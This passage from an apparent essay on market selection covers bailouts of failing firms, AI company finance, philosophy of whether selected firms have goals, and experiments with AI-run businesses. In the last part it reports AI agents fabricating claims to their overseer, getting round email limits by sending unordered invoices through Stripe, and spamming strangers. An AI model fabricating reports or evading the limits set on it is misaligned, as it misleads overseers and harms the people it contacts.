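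In a crisis, firms with little cash fail first, and they may not be the ones with the highest costs. Suppose Firm C has borrowed heavily to expand, and a banking panic cuts off its credit. If C closes and A and B take over its customers in proportion to their size, the industry's average cost rises from £9.30 to about £9.63. A short-term loan would keep C open, and C could repay it.

Someone still has to distinguish C from a firm that can never repay. Walter Bagehot proposed a rule for this in 1873. In a panic, a central bank should lend freely, but at a high interest rate and only against good security. The high rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere, and a firm whose assets are worth less than its debts will have little good security to offer. The rule works less well for a company whose main assets are its staff and methods, since a lender cannot easily sell them.

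Reorganization, like a rescue, can save a sound business that has too much debt. *Zombies at Large?* uses data on business credit in 17 advanced economies over 150 years. Booms in business borrowing, unlike booms in household borrowing, were rarely followed by a lasting slump, but recessions were deeper and longer where bad debts were harder to resolve. The paper recommends swift reorganization or liquidation. Reorganization softens the budget constraint very little, because the creditors bear the loss.

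Hard budget constraints can also prevent good projects that take a long time. Suppose that capable entrepreneurs in Dewatripont and Maskin's model can choose between a quick project that returns £1.4 million on £1 million and a slow one that returns £3 million on £2 million. After the first year, when the slow project needs a second loan, lenders cannot tell it from a poor one. If they refuse all second loans, every capable entrepreneur chooses the quick project. When nine out of ten entrepreneurs are capable, lenders and entrepreneurs together gain £3.6 million from quick projects. If lenders made second loans, the total gain could be at least £7 million, even if the one poor project lost its whole £2 million. If only three in ten are capable, making second loans loses money, because the £3 million gain on their projects is less than the loss of at least £3.5 million on the other seven.

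Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might explain why German and Japanese firms, which relied on long relationships with large banks, seemed less focused on short-term profit than British and American ones, though they called their model highly stylized. Later research on Japan describes the effects of such relationships when many of the projects turned out to be poor.

Research that would lose money under competition can be profitable for a firm with market power. Suppose that research costing £3 million would cut a firm's costs by £1 a unit, and the firm sells two million units a year. If rivals copy the new method after one year, the firm saves only £2 million before competition forces the price down, so it does not do the research. If it keeps the method to itself for two years, it saves £4 million. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that innovation among British firms was highest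 at intermediate levels of competition. But a protected firm may waste its extra profit, and the Great Lakes mines stayed overstaffed through a century of protection.

### Who would rescue an AI company?

Companies that develop advanced AI have relied heavily on investors' money to cover losses and pay for data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), which drew on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge for shares it had promised to investors.

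Investors who cover a company's operating losses because they expect profits later do not create a soft budget constraint in Kornai's sense, since they can stop at any time and lose their own money if they are wrong. But while they continue, an AI company's survival depends largely on its ability to raise money. As in Blume and Easley's models, a badly run company can then survive as long as enough wealthy people expect it to become profitable.

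Even without government involvement, these companies may soften their budgets by financing one another. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a critical opinion column by Horowitz from late 2026, cites the International Monetary Fund on 14 deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, linked to $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Horowitz adds that the chipmaker Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion in guarantees. A supplier that has invested in a customer, guaranteed its debts and relied on its orders is in much the same position as Dewatripont and Maskin's bank after the first loan, because helping the customer again may cost less than letting it fail.

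Credit markets did not treat a rescue of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, as certain. Horowitz reports that the yearly cost of insuring its debt had reached 1,314 basis points, or about 13 per cent of the amount insured. If creditors recover 40 per cent after a default, this price implies a chance of default of up to 22 per cent a year. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would not pay so much, though they might expect a rescue of a larger company.

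The public argument about bailouts began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing its data centres. She soon withdrew the word, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Campaigners were not reassured, and The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* states that OpenAI has also asked the White House for tax credits and loans.

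State shareholdings have become part of the same debate. The American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Townhall reports that Altman later offered the government 5 per cent of OpenAI and that the administration considered the offer, while Horowitz reports that President Trump has raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia. Townhall argues that a government that owns part of a company is unlikely to let it fail. But a small stake gives the government only a weak financial reason to rescue a company, because an owner of 5 per cent gets back only 5 cents of each dollar of shareholder value that the rescue preserves.

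Other motives for a rescue are stronger. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. A House resolution drafted by the Texas Democrat Casar (2026) attributes up to 75 per cent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022 to AI-related shares. A crash in those shares would therefore hurt many voters who never chose to invest in AI.

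The resolution, introduced in late October 2026, calls on Congress to refuse new funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and banks facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market, and to support the people harmed instead. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relays a report that a Democratic senator planned a Senate version. Democrats won both houses in November, by wide margins according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so such resolutions are more likely to pass in 2027.

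Even if they pass, they are not binding, and Dewatripont and Maskin's bank shows why such a promise is hard to believe. Suppose a half-built data centre has cost $10 billion, and another $5 billion would finish it and make it worth $7 billion. Finishing it will then look sensible, whatever Congress promised earlier. The government could still finish the building but let the shareholders lose everything and replace the managers. Managers would then have little reason to count on a rescue. But Dewatripont and Maskin note that threats against entrepreneurs are not very credible if their work is needed to complete the project. An AI company's leading researchers could quit, so a rescuer might have to offer them good terms.

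Help can also come through regulation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They classify as covert a bill passed by the Senate in November 2026 that would, among other things, favour data centre construction. This stretches the term, because easier permits help sound and failing companies alike. Another of their examples would affect selection more directly. On 12 November, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's systems might then pay less for the damage, and a more careful competitor would lose part of its advantage.

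## Whether selection gives firms goals of their own

Friedman's claim that surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit does not require that firms want anything. Some theories in the philosophy of biology suggest a stronger claim, that selection gives a firm goals of its own, even if nobody who works there shares them. A hypothetical firm makes this stronger claim easier to test.

Marsh's sells timber to house builders, and its quotes expire after thirty days. Nobody at the firm remembers why. Perhaps the founder liked to print a new price list every month. Most rivals hold a quote for six months, which builders prefer. Every merchant buys a load for £80, spends £12 on handling it and charges £100, which leaves £8. About once a decade, the cost of a load jumps to £104 within a few weeks. Rivals that honour their old quotes then lose £16 on every load, and some of them close. Marsh's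 charges £124 as soon as its quotes lapse and still makes £8 a load. After forty years, it is one of the few old merchants left.

The argument that Marsh's has a goal runs as follows:

1. Marsh's and merchants like it still use the thirty-day rule because the rule kept such merchants in business when costs jumped.
2. The function of a routine is the effect that made selection keep it. The function of the rule is therefore to protect the firm against jumps in cost.
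3. If the functions of a system's parts all contribute to one end, that end is the system's goal.
4. Marsh's therefore has the goal of staying in business, even if its owners would gladly sell up and no clerk has ever thought about it.

### What the rule is for

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In 1984, Ruth Millikan proposed a historical version, in which a thing has a function if its ancestors had some effect that helped to get them copied.

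The philosopher Justin Garson gives two reasons for accepting a theory of this kind. It explains how an effect can account for its own cause. For example, zebras have stripes partly because stripes deterred biting flies in the past. It also allows for failure, because a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. The thirty-day rule annoys builders and makes extra work for the clerks, but these effects are not its function because they did not keep Marsh's in business. Satisfying the founder's fondness for new price lists is not its function either, because that fondness explains why the rule began, not why firms with the rule lasted. If costs jump the day after a quote goes out, the rule does not protect Marsh's on that order, but protection is still its function.

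Millikan's requirement of copying is hard to apply to Marsh's, which has stayed open rather than been copied, though one could argue that each new clerk copies the rule from an older one. Garson drops the requirement and counts as a function any activity that made a thing last longer than others in its population. His example is neurons, which do not reproduce but persist for different lengths of time because of what they do. He thinks some social institutions may gain functions in the same way.

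The difficulty is that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because wearing down one rock does not affect another. His critics then described rocks that do affect each other, by smashing together in a rockfall or grinding in a tumbler. Garson now says members of a population must affect one another's ability to use a common resource, as animals do at a pool of water. Timber merchants meet this condition because they compete to sell to the same builders.

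If each merchant had a valley to itself, with its own builders and sawmills, the same merchants might close for the same reasons, but the rule at Marsh's would have no function on Garson's definition. This seems odd, since the rule would have helped the firm just as much. Garson includes the condition so that functions don't depend on an observer's choices. An observer could group merchants by any regional boundary, but whether they share customers is a fact about the world.

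Brandon Conley, another critic, would still require copying, except where something that already has a function produced the uncopied thing to serve that function. If Marsh's had a pricing committee whose job was to limit risk, the committee's rules could inherit a function from that job, but a rule set on a founder's whim could not.

### Sorting firms and shaping them

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a schoolroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on who taught that child. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) gives an exact statement of Sober's claim, that selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits".

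The closures explain why so many old timber merchants use thirty-day quotes, but not why Marsh's does, because its founder would have printed the same monthly list if every rival had prospered. Garson accepts Sober's point but thinks it doesn't harm his theory, since biologists who ask about stripes want to know why zebras in general have them. A general explanation of this kind is enough to give the thirty-day rule a function at Marsh's, as at any other merchant. But people who say Marsh's has a goal usually want the goal to explain what Marsh's does, and a fact about merchants in general cannot explain that on its own.

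Karen Neander replied to Sober that repeated selection does more than sort. By making a useful trait common, it creates more individuals in which the next useful change can appear. Suppose that each merchant who uses the thirty-day rule has a 1 per cent chance each year of thinking of a further clause, which ties the price to a published timber index. The chance that at least one of them thinks of the clause in a given year is about 5 per cent if five merchants use the rule and about 39 per cent if fifty do. Selection for the rule would then be part of the reason the clause exists.

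Garson agrees that selection can do this but thinks it explains only why a trait occurs in the population, not why one member has it. This kind of accumulation also needs faithful copying, which is rare between firms.

A different reply works better for firms than for animals. An animal gets its genes at conception, so if we ask whether it could have had different ones, we soon have to ask whether it would still have been the same animal. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, argues that it would be surprising if the scope of selection depended on such a question, and that the case for Sober's view relies on a faulty test of explanatory relevance. The question hardly arises for firms. Suppose Hall's, a rival, notices which merchants survived the last jump and adopts thirty-day quotes. If the thirty-day merchants had failed instead, Hall's would have kept its six-month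 quotes and would still have been Hall's. So the market's sorting helps explain why this particular firm has the rule.

But somebody at Hall's knew what the rule was for, at least when the firm adopted it. The same is true of a firm that tries long quotes, loses money and goes back to short ones. Selection best explains a particular firm's routine when its managers have noticed what selection did, and those are also the cases where someone in the firm is most likely to hold the goal.

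### Elster against Cohen

Social scientists have argued for decades, mostly over Marx, about explaining things by their benefits. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the Marxist claim that a society has the property laws it has because they help production grow. He thought we could have good evidence for such a claim before knowing how the benefit brings about the laws. The social theorist Jon Elster thought biologists could explain things by their benefits because natural selection supplies the mechanism, but that social scientists usually had nothing comparable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Elster held that Marx's claim made no sense as an explanation without an account of how individuals' choices produce those laws.

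There is such an account for Marsh's. Builders accept quotes, timber costs rise, banks refuse further credit to merchants that are losing money, and the merchants' owners give up. This supports Schwartz's (1993) conclusion about Marxism that Elster's demand for mechanisms is a better basis for functional explanation than Cohen's appeal to general laws.

The demand still rules out many claims. For example, to show that the market preserved long meetings because they keep staff loyal, one would have to show that companies with shorter meetings closed or shrank because their staff were less loyal. Since the studies of Italian and French industry found that even productivity was at most weakly related to growth, I expect most such claims about a single routine to fail.

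Elster also objected that functional explanation requires strange collective subjects, such as a class or a system with purposes. Schwartz replies that this objection assumes an implausible version of the principle that social facts reduce to facts about individuals. In any case, we can say what the thirty-day rule is for, and why merchants that use it are common, without supposing that Marsh's wants anything. The objection becomes relevant only if we go from saying that the rule has a function to saying that the firm has a goal.

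### From functions to a goal

Biologists ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal the antlers have. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) uses this example to separate functions, which belong to traits, from goals, which belong to activities or whole organisms. The two can differ even for a single behaviour. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but the benefit is probably something correlated with the light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, a clerk at Marsh's responds to the date on a quote, but the benefit to the firm concerns the cost of timber.

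For the philosopher Ernest Nagel, the signs that a system has a goal are that it can reach the same end by different routes and that it compensates when something pushes it off course, as the body does to keep blood about 90 per cent water. Suppose a large builder tells Marsh's that it will buy only at a price fixed for six months. A firm whose goal was to protect itself could buy the timber on the day of the quote and store it. The clerks at Marsh's just apologize and turn the order down. The rule's function is to protect the firm, but the firm does not pursue protection as a goal in Nagel's sense.

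If the owner did think of storing the timber, Marsh's would pass Nagel's test, but only because someone in the firm had understood what needed protecting. A firm could also behave flexibly without such a person. The yard manager might habitually fill the shed whenever a big order comes in, and this habit, together with the thirty-day rule, could protect the firm in most circumstances without anybody seeing the connection. But the firm would need another lucky habit for every new circumstance.

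Okasha's own condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness, and its behaviour must tend to further that goal. Two of his examples show how unity can partly fail:

- In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The fly has fewer viable sperm, but the X chromosome gets into more of the offspring.
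- An ant with a certain parasite climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat it, which is what the parasite needs.

Firms have equivalents of both. A bonus scheme may last because it suits the sales staff who administer it. Ordering software supplied by a sawmill may steer the firm towards that sawmill's most expensive timber. Suppose that over ten years the thirty-day rule is worth £200,000 to Marsh's, while the bonus scheme costs it £60,000 and the software £40,000. Marsh's is still £100,000 better off than a rival with none of the three, and outlives it. Market selection acts on the total, so a firm's survival does not show that each of its routines helped it survive.

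Organisms usually suppress such conflicts, for instance by giving each chromosome in a pair an equal chance of being passed on. Firms have audits, profit sharing and promotion rules, but the earlier sections gave reasons to think these work much less well. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's 2018 book treats organisms as the main examples of biological agents because groups and genes do not readily show the same unity. In their degree of unity, most firms look more like groups than like organisms.

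Even the overall goal is less clear for a firm, because what helps it grow can endanger its survival. Unless growth or survival dominates, each of a firm's routines may have a function without all of them serving a single purpose. A firm whose routines all served survival would still not be maximizing profit, as with Dutta and Radner's cautious firm.

Even when unity holds, Okasha does not conclude that the organism literally wants anything. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that they "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The bees are only following their hormones, and "want" is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved. So selection alone could establish at most that we can usefully describe Marsh's as if it wanted to survive.

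### Whether "as if" is good enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a goal is little more than behaving as if one had it. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act to satisfy those desires. In his view, if this reliably predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives, it has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real goals from as-if ones, but points out that there can still be clear cases of each.

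One of Okasha's examples is the *Portia* spider, which takes long detours to reach its prey and seems to plan them. Experiments showed that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. A biologist who explained the detours as planned would understand them less well and make wrong predictions wherever the lines did not match the route to the prey.

Similarly, for forty years, anyone who assumed that Marsh's wanted to protect its margins would have correctly predicted that it would refuse long quotes. The assumption leads to the wrong prediction when the large builder asks for a fixed price and storing the timber would have been safe and profitable. A large company with a treasurer, a purchasing department and a risk committee would probably pass many more of these tests. On Dennett's view, such a company can have goals however it developed, so its history of selection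 would be at most a reason to expect them.

### Goals that come from decisions

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it forms judgements about how things are, has aims, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. Whether a group meets these conditions depends on how it makes decisions, not on selection, so a newly founded company can qualify.

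Their central argument uses a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors of Marsh's agree that the firm should offer six-month quotes only if timber costs have settled and builders would order more.

| | Have costs settled? | Would builders order more? | Offer six-month quotes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Marsh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mr Okoro | Yes | No | No |
| Ms Lind | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

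If the board takes a majority vote on every question, it accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. To be consistent, it needs another procedure, such as voting only on the two conditions and then doing whatever the answers imply. Marsh's would then offer six-month quotes, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision and the reasons for it belong to the firm, in the sense that one cannot find them by counting the members' opinions.

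This gives a firm goals that its members need not hold, as the argument from selection was meant to do, but the goals are different. If Marsh's board has never discussed the thirty-day rule, protecting the firm from jumps in cost is the rule's function but not one of the firm's goals. The rule's function can even conflict with those goals. The board may have adopted the goal of being the merchant builders like best, while the rule that keeps the firm in business annoys them.

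Selection may still affect which decision procedures and aims are common among surviving firms. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that corporations fit a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, and that Darwinian selection among them "naturally leads to a survival drive". His evidence that a corporation is distinct from its members is that Apple was able to get rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

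The Apple example supports List and Pettit's view, since it concerns how a company reaches a decision. The claim about a survival drive is weaker. Marsh's has survived by following a rule about dates, and selection would favour that rule just as much if nobody there cared whether the firm lasted. Kuipers does mention one aim that managers pursue for the firm's sake, which is to persuade shareholders to leave their money in it.

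### Goals read off the market

The political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that theories of rational choice need not describe anyone's psychology. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), where competition leaves people few options, a theorist can work out what interests to attribute to them from their position alone, and can replace one person with another without changing the pattern of behavior. The theory of the firm is one of their examples, so on this view the explanation of a firm's behavior lies outside the firm. Another example is political parties, which compete for office and are easier to predict than individual voters.

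The approach works best under scarcity. Peasants close to starvation avoid risk, whatever their temperaments, because those who gamble and lose go hungry. Timber merchants who make £8 a load are in a milder version of the same position. If they made £50, most could absorb a loss of £16 a load for a season, and we could infer little from their position about how they quote.

Satz and Ferejohn keep a role for individuals by requiring a structural explanation to be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do, which is a looser version of Elster's demand. Protevi's notes also include a warning against inferring a general human psychology from behaviour in tightly constrained situations. The warning applies to firms too. If any merchant in that market would have to quote cautiously or go out of business, a merchant's caution is poor evidence that it has a goal of its own.

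### What to expect from Marsh's, and whom to blame

Suppose a sawmill offers merchants a guaranteed price for a year, which would make six-month quotes safe. Knowing the function of the thirty-day rule gives no reason to expect Marsh's to accept. The rule will probably stay until somebody questions it, even though it no longer protects the firm. Someone who takes the intentional stance would predict that Marsh's accepts, and should stop describing the firm as wanting safety if it doesn't. On List and Pettit's view, the prediction depends on who in the firm receives the offer, whether it reaches the board, and what the board has said it is trying to do. Satz and Ferejohn's approach doesn't predict what Marsh's will do, but it does predict that, if margins stay thin, most of the merchants still open some years later will be offering long quotes backed by guaranteed prices.

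Suppose Marsh's raises its price halfway through a job during a jump in costs. The small builder who had counted on the old price goes bankrupt, and a family spends the winter in a house without a roof. The rule has served its function. We can use Garson's theory to say when a trait fails, but not whether its effects are right or wrong, so the rule's function is no reason to excuse or condemn Marsh's. On Dennett's approach, the question is practical, and a fine makes sense as a deterrent if the firm's behaviour responds to fines.

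List and Pettit think that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one is taken. Marsh's has a board that could have reviewed the rule at any meeting, so it is responsible even though nobody living chose the rule. Its directors can also be blamed for never asking about it. But Kuipers points out that social pressure changes a person's conduct largely through shame and guilt, which a corporation does not feel. He denies that this makes corporations irresponsible by nature, since the law lets a board consider the interests of customers and neighbours as long as it can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest.

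If Satz and Ferejohn are right about the timber trade, blaming Marsh's will do little to help the next family, because a merchant that held its prices out of kindness might not survive the next jump in timber costs. A law requiring every merchant to honour its price until the job was finished would affect them all equally. They would have to charge more in ordinary years or buy their timber in advance, and the rule that nobody at Marsh's can explain would give the firm no advantage.

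## Whether markets would select AI-run firms

AI-run firms might meet Lewontin's conditions better than human-run firms do, mainly because their owners could copy them more accurately. But the AI-run businesses that have reported results so far are small experiments, and their owners have mostly shielded them from the market.

### What AI-run businesses have done

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco that sells snacks, candles and books. Observer reported in May 2026 that Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, had signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors online, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

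Luna estimated that the shop would cost about $14,300 a month to run and bring in $6,000 to $8,000, so the $100,000 would last 12 to 16 months, less than half the three-year lease. But Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, hopes to keep the shop open for the full lease and to try new models as they appear. The shop is therefore unlikely to go bankrupt while Andon Labs has money and remains interested, and its losses may lead the founders to change the model that manages it but probably not to close it. In May, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under another agent. The agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and the café took in about $1,068 in its first week.

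The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI to find out what AI agents could do, and shared the job of chief executive with an agent named Kyle. Other agents headed technology, sales and personnel, and one supervised a human intern. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months. But they rarely kept working without prompting, and Ratliff had to check their reports because he estimated that they fabricated about a tenth of what they told him. By May 2026, the company had earned nothing and Kyle had found no investors, so its survival depended on Ratliff.

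Bottleneck Labs has run two trials in which AI agents get real money and real commercial tasks. In one, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. It spent $99.50 of its initial $350, all of it on a service that pays people to test apps, and set up the offer so that testers would buy the app. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

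In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments, and were told to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, they had spent about $360 between them, and their only income was $5 that one model paid itself. Bottleneck Labs also paid about $2,800 for their computing, an average of $400 each, which was more than the $300 each had started with. If the businesses had paid for their own computing, they might well have gone bankrupt. Instead, Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the agents, running on Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5, after they had sent strangers spam and invoices for work nobody had ordered.

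The lack of revenue doesn't show which of the seven businesses was best, or even that all were bad, because they had only 11 genuine visitors in total. If one visitor in fifty would normally buy something, there was an 80 per cent chance that none of the 11 would.

### Copying a whole firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2025), developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that AI-run firms would copy themselves well. It assumes AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. A company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, with skills and judgement intact, or copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. A successful firm would then be a template for new ones, something Gwern Branwen said human corporations lack. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how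 such firms will work.

Even a perfect copy of a firm's staff may not reproduce its success. If AI agents ran Station Bakery, which earned its extra profit by selling to commuters, its owner could set up the same agents in a side street overnight. The new shop would have the same recipes and prices but no commuters. Heritability would be high for a firm that succeeds through good decisions and low for one that succeeds through its location or reputation.

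Patel also expects data and other intellectual property to matter more once labour is easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy workers just as skilled, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it. A firm could therefore copy itself far more accurately than its rivals could copy it. Exact copying would mainly help successful firms grow, as it already does for restaurant chains.

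Copying agents would also preserve their mistakes. When one of HurumoAI's agents made something up, the claim stayed in its memory as fact. One agent, Kyle, invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment in the company, and a copy of Kyle would remember both. A new human employee might question the investment.

AI-run firms may also change more abruptly than human-run ones. Many would probably rent their base model, the trained model their agents run on, from a developer. If the developer withdraws it, every firm that relied on it has to move its agents to another model, which may make different decisions. In the Price equation, the resulting changes in firms' costs count as transmission, and they can erase an advantage that the market had begun to reward.

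If copying works very well, there may be few firms left to select among. Patel asks why a firm that could copy any team it needed would buy from other companies at a markup, and whether the first fully automated firm would take over the economy. He thinks such a takeover is not inevitable, because a very large firm's plans can drift from what customers want, and profit and loss correct them. But inside such a firm, head office would decide which departments got more money and computing. The market would act on the firm's overall result, as it did with the company that owned both hotels and oil fields.

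### Firms that share a base model

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions. As the essay *The Selfish Machine* summarizes his case, GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek provide the variation, successive versions of each form lines of descent, and the market removes the companies that fall behind. A few competing base models are enough for selection among base models, but whether they are enough for selection among thousands of firms depends on how much firms using the same base model differ.

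In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, models with the same instruction and equipment started different businesses. Qwen 3.8 sold audits of computer code, Grok 4.5 sold rewritten CVs and GPT 5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that weren't attracting buyers. But Qwen and Grok both got around limits on their email by sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails the recipient itself. Almost all the agents also spent most of the 72 hours idle. Each model ran only once, so it would take repeated runs to tell how much of the variety came from the models and how much from chance.

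Suppose unit costs have a standard deviation of £1 among human-run firms and 50p among firms that share a base model. The variance among the firms that share a model is then a quarter as large. With φ at 0.1, selection lowers their average cost by 2.5p a round, compared with 10p for the human-run firms. Firms that share a model would still differ in their instructions, data, tools, cash and owners, so some selection would continue. A better base model could improve them all at once, but that would be transmission rather than selection among the firms.

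Selection among AI-run firms that share a base model would not remove a weakness in that model, just as it does not remove waste common to every firm. A firm using a different base model might take customers from all of them, but they could respond by switching to its model, which would leave the industry more uniform than before.

### Whether firms would come and go faster

AI agents can start a business quickly. Qwen and Grok both had a service on sale and were writing to possible customers within three days. Firms might not close any faster, though. An online business with no staff or premises costs very little while it does nothing. Muse, one of the seven models, paused for more than 40 hours, and a business with no bills could stay idle for years. Such dormant firms would hardly affect selection, since they would have no market share to lose. Andon Market, by contrast, has to pay rent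 and wages whether or not it sells anything.

Faster turnover can speed up selection even if each round depends mostly on luck. Suppose an industry has equal numbers of good and bad firms. The good firms grow 10 percentage points a year faster on average, and luck varies each firm's yearly growth with a standard deviation of 30 points. At the end of every period, investors pair the firms at random and replace the slower-growing firm in each pair with a copy of the faster one.

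- If the period is a year, the good firm wins 59 per cent of the mixed pairs, and good firms go from 50 to 55 per cent of the industry.
- If the period is a month, the good firm wins only 53 per cent of the mixed pairs, but after twelve rounds good firms make up 66 per cent of the industry.

Monthly rounds of selection work only if a firm's quality affects its growth from the first month. New plants tend to build up customers slowly, and copying software doesn't make customers notice a firm sooner. If a good firm takes a year to find its customers, monthly rounds replace firms almost at random. So AI-run firms could go through many more generations than the ten Yudkowsky allowed for corporations without adapting much more.

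### Prompt, agent, base model, developer or firm

When an AI-run firm succeeds, the market may be selecting its prompt, its agents or their base model rather than the firm itself. The prompt, or set of instructions, might work as well in other firms. The agents, which combine a prompt with a base model, tools and a memory, could be moved by their owner to another business. The firm's success also brings income to the developer of the base model.

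*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that competition can select software even when every firm maximizes profit. In the model, each firm owns one machine, and the machine's software divides its output between goods for people and new machines with the same software. In the efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement, and the rest of its output is goods. Occasionally, a small error produces software that makes slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods.

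If buyers can see exactly what software a machine contains, faulty machines sell for less. Firms then run them less, so they multiply slowly and disappear. But if buyers see only an imperfect signal of what each machine produces, they usually mistake a machine with a small fault for a good one. Ely and Szentes show that as the fault gets smaller, the penalty from lower prices shrinks much faster than the faulty machine's advantage in copying itself.

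Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault makes a machine multiply 1 per cent faster, but the resulting lower prices reduce its growth by 0.1 per cent. A fault ten times as large makes the machine multiply 10 per cent faster, but lower prices reduce its growth by a hundred times as much, or 10 per cent. The smaller fault spreads because it gives the machine a net advantage, which the larger one does not. Once the smaller fault is common, another small fault can spread in the same way. The only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines, and people have nothing to consume.

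The result depends on small errors going uncorrected and on software controlling how many successors it has. Today, however, a developer can copy an AI model's files exactly, and new versions differ because the developer trains them differently. Luna does not decide how many shops will use its software. The theoretical model is still useful here because its firms earn no profit in equilibrium, so selection acts on the software rather than the firms.

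In real industries, we find out what the market is selecting by looking at which differences between firms correlate with survival. Suppose 100 firms each use base model X or Y with a cautious or bold prompt, with 25 firms in each combination. The table shows how many would survive a year in three cases.

| Base model and prompt | Market selects base models | Market selects prompts | Market selects combinations |
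|---|---|---|---|
| X, cautious | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| X, bold | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Y, cautious | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Y, bold | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the last column, 30 of the 50 firms on each base model survive, as do 30 of the 50 with each prompt, so neither the model nor the prompt predicts survival on its own. The market is selecting either the agent or the whole firm. To tell which, an economist would have to see how an agent performs after moving to another firm, keeping its memory and tools. If it still does well, its success didn't depend on the old firm's site, customers or cash.

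Firm survival alone can't show whether the market is selecting developers. A developer may offer several base models and survive the failure of one, and its investors may cover its losses for years. With only a few developers, luck could also determine which ones last.

Economists would need records of how each firm's AI agents were set up. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact AI agents keep such records for safety, covering prompts, memories, tools, changes to base models and settings. The same records would show which parts of a successful firm its copies inherited.

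The firm might be a better candidate for selection than the AI agent because it lasts longer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that an AI system may consist of dozens of models, each called up for a short task, with no lasting unit joining them. In a firm that works this way, no agent exists long enough to prosper or fail, but the firm's bank account lasts, as do the prompts and records that each new agent reads.

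### The dispute over evolvable AI

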